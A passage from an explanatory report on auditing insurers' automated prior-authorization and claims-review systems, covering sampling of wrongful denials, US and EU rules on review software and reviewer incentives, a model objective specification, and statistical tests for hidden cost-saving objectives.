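The payer can break this loop by having clinicians reread a random sample of both denials and approvals. They should see the records that were available at the time, but not the original decision, the software's score or the payer's reasons. Mixing approvals with denials keeps the clinicians from guessing the original decision and lets the payer measure wrongful payments, which appeals never reveal. If two clinicians read each file independently, the payer can also see how often the criteria leave room for disagreement.

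The number of files depends on the precision the payer wants. To estimate a wrongful share *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*².

If about 13% of denials are wrongful, estimating that rate to within three percentage points requires reviewing 483 files. Estimating it to within five points requires 174 files, and to within one point, 4,345. These numbers are nearly the same for a payer with 50,000 denials as for one with 4 million.

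Suppose a payer approves 900,000 requests and denies 100,000. Clinicians reread 483 denials and find that 63 met the criteria, and they reread 1,200 approvals and find that 36 did not meet them. The payer can estimate that 10% to 16% of its denials and 2% to 4% of its approvals were wrong. The range for denials is narrower than the 8.8% to 97.8% estimated from appeals in the earlier example. At $100 per reading, the 1,683 files would cost about $168,000, or 17 cents per request.

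An overall average can hide a much higher error rate for one service or group of patients, so each important service or group needs its own sample. In the inspector general's 2026 review, insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Rereading a few hundred of those denials would help show whether the difference was justified.

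### Predicting which appeals would succeed

Software could also help choose which denials to reread. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) presents a collection of 8,311 documents on US coverage, including laws, contracts, Medicare and Medicaid rules, and summaries of past appeals. It also presents a test in which a model reads a short description of a denial and predicts whether an independent reviewer would overturn it. The model may also answer that the description doesn't give enough information, since "my hospital stay was denied" could describe a good decision or a bad one.

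The examples come from public databases of independent reviews in New York and California. The summaries often reveal the result, so a model could score well without learning to forecast. Gartner therefore extracted only the background a patient could have known before appealing. The outcomes of some appeals are predictable even from a brief description. For example, independent reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, among state-regulated commercial plans in California.

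Gartner intends the models for patients, caseworkers and regulators. A patient with a strong case might decide to appeal after seeing the forecast. A regulator could run a model over denials that nobody appealed and have clinicians reread the ones an independent reviewer would be most likely to overturn. This would find more mistakes per file than random sampling, but it could not replace the random sample, because files chosen because they look wrong cannot show how common mistakes are overall. The models were trained only on cases that reached an independent reviewer, so they may be unreliable for kinds of denial patients rarely contest.

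A payer could use similar forecasts against its members. Suppose two patients each request a $10,000 service, and each would have a 90% chance of winning an appeal. One has a 40% chance of appealing and the other a 2% chance. If each appeal costs the payer $500 to handle, it can expect to save $6,200 by denying the first patient and $9,810 by denying the second. The two requests are equally strong, but a payer that considered only money would have more reason to deny the patient who was less likely to appeal.

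Gartner's data covers only people who appealed, so it could not be used to train a model to find such patients. A payer's records also cover people who did not appeal, and include their ages, languages and earlier disputes. Cigna has already made a cruder forecast for a category of claims, estimating that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, described the financial logic to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

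## What laws say about objectives

A payer that denies claims and waits to see which denials are appealed is pursuing an objective, even if it has never written that objective down. Few laws regulate such objectives directly, and most instead regulate related practices, such as who may deny a request, what evidence counts, how a payer may reward its reviewers and what it must publish.

The rules also depend on who pays. Federal rules govern Medicare Advantage and override most state laws on those plans. Medicaid plans follow federal rules and their contracts with the states. States regulate the policies that insurers sell. They can't regulate plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, as law professor Daniel Schwarcz points out in InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. State insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare either,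 so Washington State's new law on AI in coverage review doesn't bind the WISeR firm that works in the state.

### Who may deny a request

Before a Medicare Advantage plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other qualified professional who knows Medicare's coverage criteria must review the decision, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization determinations*. Medicaid managed-care contracts must similarly allow only someone with appropriate expertise to deny care, according to eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services*. Neither provision sets a minimum time for the review.

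Many states have added rules about software, and California's came first among those compared here. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four more states that passed restrictions in 2025. Others followed in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

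| State law | Applies from | Main limit on denials for lack of medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas SB 815 | January 2026 | Software may not make a denial, even partly |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny, and may not rely solely on AI |
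| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually |
| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | AI may review a request first but may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | AI may not decide alone, and the insurer must disclose its use |
| Colorado HB 1139 | January 2027 | A qualified professional must review a denial |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part, and AI may not supersede that person's judgement |
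| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement |

Illinois also passed a law on downcoding, in which a payer replaces the code on a bill with a cheaper one. From January 2028, a person must make or review every such change. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a similar Indiana measure that requires human review of the medical record.

Whether software may recommend a denial could depend on small differences in a law's wording. A draft of Texas's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred review companies from using software to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial or to "assist in making" one. The enacted text bars them only from using it to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A doctor who reads a file and agrees with the software's recommendation has arguably made the whole decision, but one who signs without reading has left at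 least part of it to the software. Because legislators dropped the stricter wording, a court might well allow recommendations, though the word "partly" still leaves room for a challenge.

According to the American Medical Association, earlier versions of Arizona's bill focused on AI, but the final law applies to any denial based on medical necessity. The medical director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", whether that source is a language model, a nurse or a list of codes. This wording avoids arguments about what counts as AI. Cigna, for example, denies that its batch-denial system PxDx is an "algorithm", but that dispute would matter much less under Arizona's law. Signing denials in batches is also harder to reconcile with a requirement for individual review than with a rule that only forbids relying on software alone.

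Most state bills that Schwarcz has seen would require a human to sign off on decisions. Such a rule doesn't limit how many cases a payer sends to that person, so it would not restrict an adjustable cut-off like EviCore's. California's ban on software that delays care might apply, since a referred request takes longer than an approved one. But that reading would make almost any system that sorts requests illegal, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

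### What evidence a payer may use

The Medicare Advantage rule that CMS adopted in 2023 has applied to coverage since January 2024. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a plan must consider Medicare's coverage criteria, whether the service is reasonable and necessary, and the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, and it must involve its medical director where appropriate. It may not deny basic benefits using criteria the rule does not allow.

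A plan can write its own criteria only if Medicare's are not fully established. It must base its criteria on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature, and publish them with the evidence and its reasoning. If it adds detail to a general Medicare provision, it must also show that the benefits are "highly likely to outweigh any clinical harms", including harm from delay. The insurer that refused a walker because the patient had received a cane within five years would struggle to meet this standard.

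CMS applied the rule to software in a February 2024 memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. The memo allows software to assist with decisions but makes the plan responsible for the result. A system that decides from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own records does not comply. A plan also may not use AI to change its coverage criteria over time, because it must apply the criteria it has published.

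The memo also covers length-of-stay forecasts. A plan may use a forecast to prepare for a patient's care, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending that care. The plan must reassess the patient before it sends notice, and the patient must no longer meet the requirements for that level of care when coverage ends. If the patient uses the fast appeal process, the plan has the burden of proving that its decision was right.

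Holland & Knight (2026) treated CMS's guardrails as current in May 2026. The CMS memo is guidance, however, and gets its legal force from the regulation it explains. CMS proposed separate AI rules for Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

California has a looser rule on group data, which bars software from basing its determination "solely on a group dataset". Washington and Colorado have similar provisions. nH Predict makes its forecasts from group data but also uses facts about the individual patient, so UnitedHealth could argue that the tool doesn't rely solely on group data. CMS's requirement to reassess the patient is clearer because it applies no matter how much of the forecast came from group data.

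### How a payer may reward reviewers

Medicaid has the most direct federal rule on financial incentives. Medicaid contracts must require that pay for "individuals or entities" that review care is "not structured so as to provide incentives" to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services, so the rule covers outside companies as well as employees.

A Medicaid plan could use the phrase "medically necessary" to argue that it pays a contractor only to refuse unnecessary care. But a contractor that earns $50 for every denial is also paid for wrongful ones. A fee for each refusal that stands, as in WISeR, would be hard to defend under this rule. A bonus for decisions that independent clinicians judged correct would be much easier to defend, provided that it rewarded correct approvals equally.

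Employer plans have a different rule. For disability benefits, federal regulations bar decisions about hiring, pay, dismissal or promotion "based upon the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits" (eCFR). A 2010 rule under the Affordable Care Act extended this protection to most group health plans (Ogletree Deakins; Davis Wright Tremaine, 2010). The rule exempts some older plans that have kept their terms largely unchanged.

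The Medicaid and employer rules have different gaps. The Medicaid rule mentions only compensation, while the employer rule also bars a plan from dismissing a nurse for approving too many requests. But the employer rule refers to individuals, so a plan might still pay a review company a percentage of savings. The company would then make more money from more denials, even if none of its employees received a bonus for them. Federal law separately requires people who control employer plans to act in members' interests, which gives members another argument against such a contract.

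A Medicare Advantage rule also limits financial incentives for physicians, but it mainly concerns doctors who provide care. It is poorly suited to nurses and therapists whose supervisors judge them on patients' lengths of stay.

### What a payer must report

Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans have had to give the provider a specific reason when they deny a prior authorization request. By March 31 each year, they must also publish a list of the services that need authorization, the shares of requests they approved and denied, the share they approved after appeal, and the average and median decision times. Medicaid managed-care plans have a similar duty. Both rules exclude drugs.

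The percentages combine all services, which can hide a serious change in one of them. Suppose a plan receives 95,000 routine requests and denies 2%, and receives 5,000 nursing-facility requests and denies 40%. Its published denial rate is 3.9%. If it begins denying 60% of the nursing-facility requests, another 1,000 patients lose coverage, but the published rate rises only to 4.9%.

Washington also requires insurers to report the percentage of denials that AI "aided". This percentage could be useful, but the regulator will need to define "aided". If software approves 700 requests and refers 300 to clinicians, who deny 100, one insurer could report that AI aided all 100 denials because it selected the requests for clinicians to review. Another insurer with the same system could report that AI aided none because clinicians made every denial.

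The Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) requires payers, from January, to tell regulators which review functions use AI and at what points, how people oversee denials, and how the payers keep audit information. Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit and inspect a review company's automated system at any time, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. These provisions could help a regulator discover an objective that isn't apparent from a denial rate, but neither state requires the payer to publish the objective.

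### What a system may optimise

California's definition of AI refers to systems that work for "explicit or implicit objectives", but SB 1120 does not list which objectives are acceptable. The closest it comes is requiring that the software be reviewed and revised periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability". The law doesn't define accuracy, so a payer could measure it against the coverage criteria or against its own past decisions.

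Medicare Advantage rules come closer to setting an objective. Another part of the 2023 rule, section 422.138, allows prior authorization for basic benefits only to confirm diagnoses or other medical criteria and to ensure that care is medically necessary. CMS's memo adds that software "should only be used to ensure fidelity" with the plan's published internal criteria. Together, they make applying the criteria the system's purpose, though doing so may also save money.

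State insurance commissioners rely more on general principles. In December 2023 their national association adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for governing AI, test their systems, supervise vendors and keep records that regulators can request. It does not prohibit any particular objective.

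The bulletin, which is not a new statute, reminds insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws on unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices. Typical claims-practices laws prohibit an insurer from refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation, or from failing to attempt a fair settlement once its liability is reasonably clear. In many states, a regulator must show that the conduct was a general business practice. An automated system could make such a practice easier to prove, because it may apply the same mistake to thousands of claims.

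Federal agencies are covered by a separate policy, the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 from April 2025. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health or access to government services. Agencies must test high-impact systems, assess their effects, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The impact assessment must state the system's intended purpose and expected benefit. Agencies can grant waivers, and the policy doesn't apply to private insurers running their own plans.

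A WISeR firm reviews requests on CMS's behalf, so its software could fall under the policy. CMS might reply that the software is not a principal basis for any refusal because clinicians decide every one. That argument is weaker if the clinicians usually accept the software's recommendations. Even if the policy applies, a stated purpose of reducing wasteful spending would not specify how the system distinguishes waste from covered care.

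### Three objectives under US rules

The table shows how the rules apply to three objectives a payer might give its staff or a system. California is the example of state-regulated insurance, and the last column covers self-funded employer plans.

| Objective | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | California insurance | Self-funded employer plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise spending | Forbidden as the purpose of prior authorization | Forbidden as a basis for pay if it rewards refusing necessary care | Not expressly forbidden | Forbidden in decisions about reviewers' pay and jobs if it favours people likely to deny |
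| Match past reviewers | Forbidden if the model applies unpublished criteria | Not expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
| Keep stays near the predicted length | Forecast alone may not end care, but no express ban on the staff target | Forbidden as a basis for pay if it rewards ending necessary care | Software may not end care, but no express ban on the staff target | Possibly forbidden if it affects reviewers' pay or jobs |

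The objective "minimise spending" conflicts most clearly with the Medicare Advantage rule, because a system can meet it by refusing care that meets the criteria. Proving a violation would be harder, because a plan can legitimately forecast how much it will save by refusing unnecessary care, so a savings projection does not establish that the plan chose the wrong objective. It would be stronger evidence if the plan decided to refer more requests for review because savings had fallen short, with no change in the requests or criteria.

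Outside Medicare Advantage, a payer could remove an objective from every employee's bonus and still keep it in a model. In California, a clinician would still have to make the denial, and the state's claims-practices law would apply. Neither requirement would stop the payer from choosing a model because that model sent the most expensive requests to the strictest reviewers.

None of these rules explicitly forbids **"match past reviewers"** as an objective, and past reviewers may have applied the criteria well. But if they shared a misconception, the model can learn it. In the earlier stimulator example, a model learned to refuse psychological evaluations by video even though the payer's policy accepted them. In a Medicare Advantage plan, that model would be applying an unpublished criterion, which CMS prohibits even if no programmer wrote it into the software. Retraining on uncontested denials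 could also violate the ban on using AI to shift criteria over time if it made the system stricter every year.

Under California's accuracy requirement, the payer would find the video problem only if it checked the model against the coverage criteria, because a comparison with past decisions would largely miss mistakes that the reviewers shared.

Former naviHealth employees told STAT that staff had a target of keeping stays near the predicted length. CMS now prohibits Medicare Advantage plans from ending care based on the prediction alone, but the rule applies to the coverage decision and not directly to the staff target. Coordinators could still be pressured to refer patients on the predicted date, and those referrals would not in themselves violate the rule if a physician reassessed each patient and applied the criteria correctly. Encouraging a family to agree to an earlier discharge might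 not produce a coverage decision.

UnitedHealth's alleged target was for 2023, but the rule applied only to coverage from 2024 onward. And the surviving claims are about contracts, so a finding that the company's conduct would violate today's rule would not by itself decide them.

Under an older California law, an insurer may not discontinue care under way until it has notified the treating provider and that provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. This gives the treating clinician a say before coverage ends, but the insurer still has an incentive to press for an early discharge.

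### The EU AI Act

Europe's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use them to decide whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. A system that a public health fund used to decide whether to pay for a treatment would probably be high-risk.

For private insurers, the Act lists "risk assessment and pricing" for life and health insurance. This covers software that estimates how ill an applicant is likely to become and sets a premium, but it does not mention claims handling. Ordinary private claims review probably falls outside this category, because "risk assessment" appears alongside pricing, and including the risk that a claim is invalid would read the term too broadly. An insurer that administers public healthcare benefits could still fall under the provision on public authorities.

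The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, ensure suitable data and accuracy, and design for human oversight. Providers must also record in their technical documentation "what the system is designed to optimise for". This requirement is closer to regulating objectives than anything in the American state laws. But the Act does not require providers to publish that documentation, and recording an objective does not make it acceptable.

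These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses described here.

European data-protection law gives people some protection when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is solely automated. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The judgment concerned credit, not health coverage, but a patient could make a similar argument about a claims score that a reviewer almost always follows. The score's influence might then matter more than the formal sign-off by a person at the insurer.

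### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to propose legislation overriding many of them. The order cannot repeal a state statute, and states continued to legislate. Colorado's governor signed the state's health-coverage law in June 2026.

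KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) identified AI legislation in Congress as an area to watch. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally overrides state laws regulating the business of insurance only if it specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal ban on state AI rules might therefore leave many coverage-review laws in place, while a ban that named health insurers could override them.

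### The case against tighter rules

Insurers argue that review protects premium payers and taxpayers from unnecessary bills. CMS (2023) accepts much of this, describing tools such as prior authorization as "helping to contain costs and protect beneficiaries from receiving unnecessary care". A requirement to read every denied file makes those tools more expensive. If a payer received a million requests and denied 100,000, reading the denied files at $100 each would cost $10 million, or $10 per request.

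The reading is a small expense compared with the price of an operation. For a cheap test, such as those on Cigna's PxDx list, it could cost more than the payer saves, so a payer might cover tests that patients don't need. But a payer can save money on cheap services without guessing about medical necessity if it publishes a clear list of covered diagnoses and asks the doctor to correct an incomplete code. It would still cover some unnecessary tests, and members would pay for them in their premiums. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many necessary tests the cheaper system refuses.

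The case for automation is stronger in fraud detection because a suspicious pattern may be visible only across thousands of bills. Texas accordingly exempts fraud detection and administrative support from its ban. However, insurers should not relabel ordinary coverage review to fit the exemption, because a clinic with suspicious bills also treats patients who qualify for coverage.

Insurers also warn that clinicians will become a bottleneck. The state laws mostly avoid this by letting software issue straightforward approvals at once. Colorado permits AI to assist with "expedited approvals", and Iowa lets it conduct the initial review. Delays affect the requests that software does not approve, some of which may come from the patients with the greatest need. Deadlines help only if payers employ enough reviewers to meet them. Medicaid plans now normally have seven days to decide a standard request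 and 72 hours for an urgent one, though they can extend either by up to 14 days in some circumstances.

National insurers also complain about having to follow many slightly different state laws. A single federal standard would reduce their legal costs, and it could also cover self-funded employer plans, which states can't regulate. But if the federal government overrode state laws without setting its own standard, patients would lose protections. An insurer that wanted one process everywhere could already have a clinician individually review every medical-necessity denial, although it would still need to follow different disclosure rules.

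The hardest objection to laws that require a person to make every denial is that they could preserve human errors, since software may come to apply some criteria more reliably than clinicians do. Most of these laws would also permit a careless clinician to make more mistakes than the software did. A limit on wrongful denials, backed by independent checks, would address the quality of decisions made by either people or software.

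## Writing and auditing an objective specification

Without waiting for a law, a payer can set a limit on wrongful denials in an objective specification, a governance document that states which objectives a review system may and may not pursue. The document has to cover more than software, because people and contracts can each undo the effect of careful labels.

### What the document has to settle

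The specification first states the system's purpose and the labels that developers may use to train and test it. It then sets a penalty or a limit for each kind of error. Because the penalties determine the decision threshold, whoever sets them largely decides how many people the payer refuses. A finance department has a stake in that number, so the job better suits a committee of clinicians, members and managers whose pay doesn't depend on the plan's spending.

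The committee also has to decide whether price may affect the threshold. Suppose a wrongful denial costs $40,000 and a wrongful payment costs the price of the service. The threshold that minimizes the expected cost of errors is then 0.20 at a price of $10,000 and 0.50 at a price of $40,000, so a request with a 40% chance of meeting the criteria would pass at the lower price and fail at the higher one. That difference might make sense for a discretionary benefit, but it is hard to defend when everyone who meets the criteria is entitled to payment. In that case, the committee could fix one threshold for each service.

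The specification should prohibit some objectives and inputs, above all denial quotas, savings targets and a patient's likelihood of appealing, because none of them bears on whether the patient qualifies. The remaining clauses cover vendors' pay, the measures supervisors use to judge staff, monitoring, and who approves changes.

### A specification for nerve-stimulator requests

The one-page specification below is invented for illustration, and no payer uses it. It applies to the spinal cord stimulator policy in Medicare's WISeR pilot, which has five main conditions. The software may approve a request, ask for records or refer the case, but only a clinician may deny the request.

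| Clause | Weak wording | How to comply and defeat the purpose | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Ensure appropriate, cost-effective use of stimulators." | Treat every refusal as cost-effective | "Decide whether each request meets the published policy. The coverage committee resolves contradictions in the policy." |
| Labels | "Train and test on expert-reviewed cases." | Use old denials, which the payer's own experts signed | "Two clinicians who cannot see the earlier decision mark each condition met, unmet or not shown. Keep their disagreements." |
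| Errors | "Keep wrongful denials below 5%." | Divide by all requests and add routine ones, or leave weak files pending | "At most 5% of denials and 3% of approvals may be wrong, excluding duplicate and misdirected requests. A request still open after ten days counts as a denial. The committee sets and publishes these limits." |
| Forbidden objectives | "Set no denial quotas." | Set a savings target, or a target for referrals that end in denial | "Nobody may tune, select or judge the system by denials, savings or the yield of referrals." |
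| Forbidden inputs | "Do not predict who will appeal." | Use language and past disputes, which predict it | "Use only facts that bear on a condition in the policy. Price, budgets and appeal history are barred, as is any score built from them." |
| Vendor payment | "Pay no bonus for denials." | Renew only the contracts of vendors that save the most | "Pay a fixed price per request, whatever the answer and however often the vendor reviews it. Base renewal on audited accuracy and speed." |
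| Staff measures | "Pay reviewers no bonus for denials." | Dismiss those who approve the most | "Judge reviewers by blind rereading of their approvals and denials. Denial rates may not affect pay, promotion or dismissal." |
| Language-model instructions | "The model must follow the policy." | Add "when in doubt, do not approve" to its instructions | "The instructions, reference documents and scoring test are part of this specification." |
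| Monitoring | "Review performance every year." | Report one average for all services | "Each quarter an outside body draws 300 stimulator denials and 300 approvals for rereading. Publish the results and waiting times." |
| Changes | "Management approves material changes." | Call every small change immaterial | "Log every change to the model, threshold, instructions or routing, with its expected effect on both errors. The committee approves it first. A savings shortfall is not a valid reason." |

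Under the stronger wordings, a careful payer can fail an audit by chance. If the payer must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its denials are wrong, a sample of 300 denials can contain at most eight mistakes. A payer whose true error rate is 2% would still fail about 15% of these audits. To reduce this risk, the payer could pay for a larger sample, or the committee could order a second sample before imposing a penalty.

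Paying the vendor a fixed price per request removes its reason to deny requests, but the vendor then earns more by reading less of each one, which is why renewal of its contract depends on accuracy. The vendor would also profit if the payer required authorization for more services, so the payer, not the vendor, should decide which services need review.

The ten-day rule may penalize a payer for a surgeon's slow reply. But without it, software could avoid issuing any wrongful denials by repeatedly requesting documents until the surgeon gave up. A fairer version might pause the ten-day period once, for a request that lists everything missing.

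### When the reviewer is a language model

A payer can give a language model an objective without training it, through instructions that specify what to look for and how to handle ambiguous records. A sentence about "responsible stewardship of plan funds" could make the model read unclear records more harshly, even if the coverage policy it is given is accurate. Reference documents can have the same effect if, for example, the payer includes an internal memo about spending along with the policy.

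Developers usually write several versions of the instructions and keep the one that scores best on a test, so the scoring rule acts as an objective. Suppose a developer compares two versions on a test with 100 requests that meet the criteria and 100 that don't.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak requests wrongly approved | 4 | 12 |
| Good requests wrongly flagged | 12 | 3 |
| Total errors | 16 | 15 |
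| Score if a wrongful approval counts four times | 28 | 51 |
| Score if a wrongful flag counts four times | 52 | 24 |

Lower scores are better. The versions make almost the same total number of errors, so which one scores better depends on the weights. The mix of test files also matters. If 850 of every 1,000 real requests meet the criteria, version A would wrongly flag about 102 of those 850 and version B about 26. An evenly split test understates that difference.

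A developer who scores the versions by agreement with past denials reintroduces the old reviewers' misreadings, even without training the model on their decisions. If another language model does the scoring, its instructions also belong in the specification. The specification should also include how many times the model reviews each request and how the results are combined. A payer that runs the model three times and refers a request if any run flags a doubt has a stricter system than one that takes a majority vote.

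### How existing documents compare

The closest thing to a public specification for WISeR is spread across several documents. CMS described what it wanted from applicants in its request for applications, and the participant guide covers procedure and payment. The signed participation agreements take precedence over the guide. EFF, which obtained the agreements, says they cover the firms' obligations, payment, oversight and the grounds for remedial action.

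The NAIC, the national association of state insurance commissioners, drafted a more general document in 2025, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and twelve states signed up to pilot it in 2026. It is a set of questionnaires for regulators to use when examining an insurer. The questionnaires cover how widely the company uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them.

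Vendors publish less, but in a research paper evaluating Anterior's review software, Selvaraj and colleagues specify several things that company policies leave vague.

| Clause | WISeR application criteria and participant guide | NAIC evaluation tool | Anterior's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Apply Medicare's criteria and reduce spending | Insurer describes each high-risk system | Apply the payer's guideline |
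| Labels | Applicants describe their training data | Insurer describes its data | Nurses' decisions, for testing |
| Error limits | Audits and a quality score, no cap | Insurer describes its testing, no cap | Both errors count equally, with a five-point margin between groups |
| Forbidden objectives or inputs | No selling to providers in return for a decision | None | Software never recommends denial |
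| Vendor payment | Detailed formula based on averted spending | No rule | None |
| Staff measures | None | No rule | None |
| Monitoring | Audits, surveys, data reports and an outside evaluation | Answers to regulators' questions | One test of one frozen version |
| Changes | CMS approves changes to letter templates | Insurer describes its governance | None |

WISeR is strongest on payment terms, which are secret in most private contracts. For monitoring, CMS may audit each firm every year, requires yearly attestations of compliance, and lists among its aims that firms should not increase refusals of "clinically appropriate, medically necessary" care. But neither the application criteria nor the guide bars denial quotas or savings targets, though the agreements could contain further limits.

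CMS required applicants to list every owner with a stake of at least 5%, show that ownership would not create a clear conflict of interest, and have a policy requiring board members to disclose their financial interests regularly. These requirements would identify the conflict at a firm owned by a stimulator manufacturer, but not the one CMS itself created by paying for refusals.

The application form has a similar gap. CMS asked firms what type of data they had used to train their models and how they would manage "potential adverse effects of automation and AI", but not what outcome the models had learned to predict or how the firms chose their thresholds. It also asked for "a brief savings estimate" for the selected services and regions. A budget office needs such a forecast, but an applicant could reasonably conclude that a higher estimate would help it win. EFF also obtained the guidebook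 CMS used to choose among the 66 applicants, so outsiders can check how much weight CMS gave the estimate.

The guide requires a firm that writes its own decision letters to resubmit the template to CMS for approval whenever the template changes. Oddly, it has no equivalent step for a firm that replaces its model or changes what it sends to clinicians. It does require firms to apply the documentation rules "uniformly across all reviews", which an auditor could test.

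EFF (2026) asked CMS for records of any tests of the firms' technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations (invented facts). EFF's list of the main records released so far includes none, although the firms' applications may describe some tests.

Anterior's paper defines errors most clearly, and it reports results for a single version of the software on a fixed set of cases. A payer could copy both practices. The paper's labels are less dependable because they came from nurses who reviewed each case from the same records after the software had produced its recommendation. If the nurses could see that recommendation, their decisions were not an independent check.

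The NAIC tool reaches the most insurers, and a regulator who asked good follow-up questions could use it to uncover a bad objective. But insurers describe their own systems, so the tool works best on insurers that have already written down their objectives honestly.

### Testing for an undisclosed objective

An auditor can also infer a system's objective from its behaviour. Four tests are practical, and all of them need more access than the public has.

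| Test | Access needed | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare threshold changes with budgets | Dated settings, savings reports and the reasons for each change | The payer tightens its cut-off after savings fall short |
| Match cases that differ in price | Full files, prices and decisions, or a copy of the system | The payer refuses or refers the expensive case more often |
| Look for patterns near quarter-end | The date, service, provider and reviewer for each decision | Denials rise just before someone counts savings or bonuses |
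| Compare documented and deployed settings | Read-only access to live settings, instructions and logs | The live system decides differently from the approved one |

Suppose savings missed their target in six of 24 months, and the payer tightened its cut-off five times, each time in the month after a miss. If the timing were unrelated to savings, the chance of this would be about one in 7,000. This is strong evidence that the changes were linked to the misses, but only weak evidence that the payer made them to save money, because a wave of unsuitable requests could have both increased spending and given the payer a good reason to be stricter. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can have clinicians reread requests that scored between the old and new cut-offs. If 97% of them met the criteria both before and after the wave, accuracy doesn't explain the change. Former EviCore employees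 described this kind of adjustment, but dated records of the settings would have been more reliable than their memories.

To test whether price affects decisions, an auditor might find 1,000 pairs of stimulator requests with similar medical facts but different prices. Suppose the payer treats both requests alike in 920 pairs, refers only the expensive one in 60, and refers only the cheap one in 20. If price made no difference, the 80 pairs treated differently should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But price may not be the cause, because the expensive device may be requested for patients with more complicated conditions that the matching missed.

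With a copy of the system, the auditor can avoid that problem by changing only the price in a file and running it again. If the software never receives a price, the auditor would have to vary the facility or billing code, since the software could infer the price from either. Human reviewers are harder to test this way because they may recognize a repeated file. Price sensitivity is a hidden objective only if the payer has said that price doesn't matter. An auditor would expect a payer that openly uses the cost formula to look harder at expensive requests.

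Under WISeR's payment rules, CMS explains, the firm's fee depends on the amount of the actual claim in pre-payment review and on a regional average in prior authorization. A firm that followed its fee would be harsher on expensive claims in pre-payment review, but would have no fee-based reason to treat expensive prior authorization requests for the same service that way. If an audit found this difference, medical reasons alone would not easily explain it, though it could also arise because surgeons who skip prior authorization keep different records.

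Quarter-end patterns are the easiest to find but probably also the easiest to misread, because holidays, staff shortages and a rush to clear old cases can all change the denial rate. In WISeR, CMS assigns each refusal to the quarter in which the firm first made it. Moving a refusal from early April to late March therefore brings the fee forward without increasing it, so a rise in refusals in late March would suggest cash-flow pressure or a staff target more than an effect of the fee formula.

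The pilot's exemptions also start at the beginning of a quarter. Suppose a firm refuses 200 of 1,000 requests, and 300 of the requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate. Once those doctors become exempt, the firm receives 700 requests and refuses 185, so its refusal rate rises from 20% to 26% even though none of its decisions changed. This rise could also hide a real effort to refuse more requests at the end of the previous quarter. The auditor should follow the same doctors and services from one quarter to the next.

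To compare documented and deployed settings, an auditor can run past files through the approved version and check whether the results match the live system's logs. Language models complicate this because they may give different answers to the same file. If the approved version's results vary between runs on 2% of files, about ten mismatches in 500 would be expected even if the settings were identical, while 40 would need an explanation. The test also depends on accurate logs. HIStalk, a health-technology blog, recommends a versioned history of rule changes, a record of who reviewed them, and time-stamped logs that staff can add to but not alter.

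A mismatch can favour patients. For example, EFF uncovered Innovaccer's plan to approve every request in Ohio, which was a very large departure from the intended design.

A payer that set a harsh threshold on its first day and never changed it would pass three of the four tests. The price comparison might detect it, but only if the harshness varied with price. Blind rereading would show that too many denials were wrong, but not why. To find out why, an auditor needs contracts, bonus plans and messages between managers, and usually the legal power to demand them.

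### Where cost belongs

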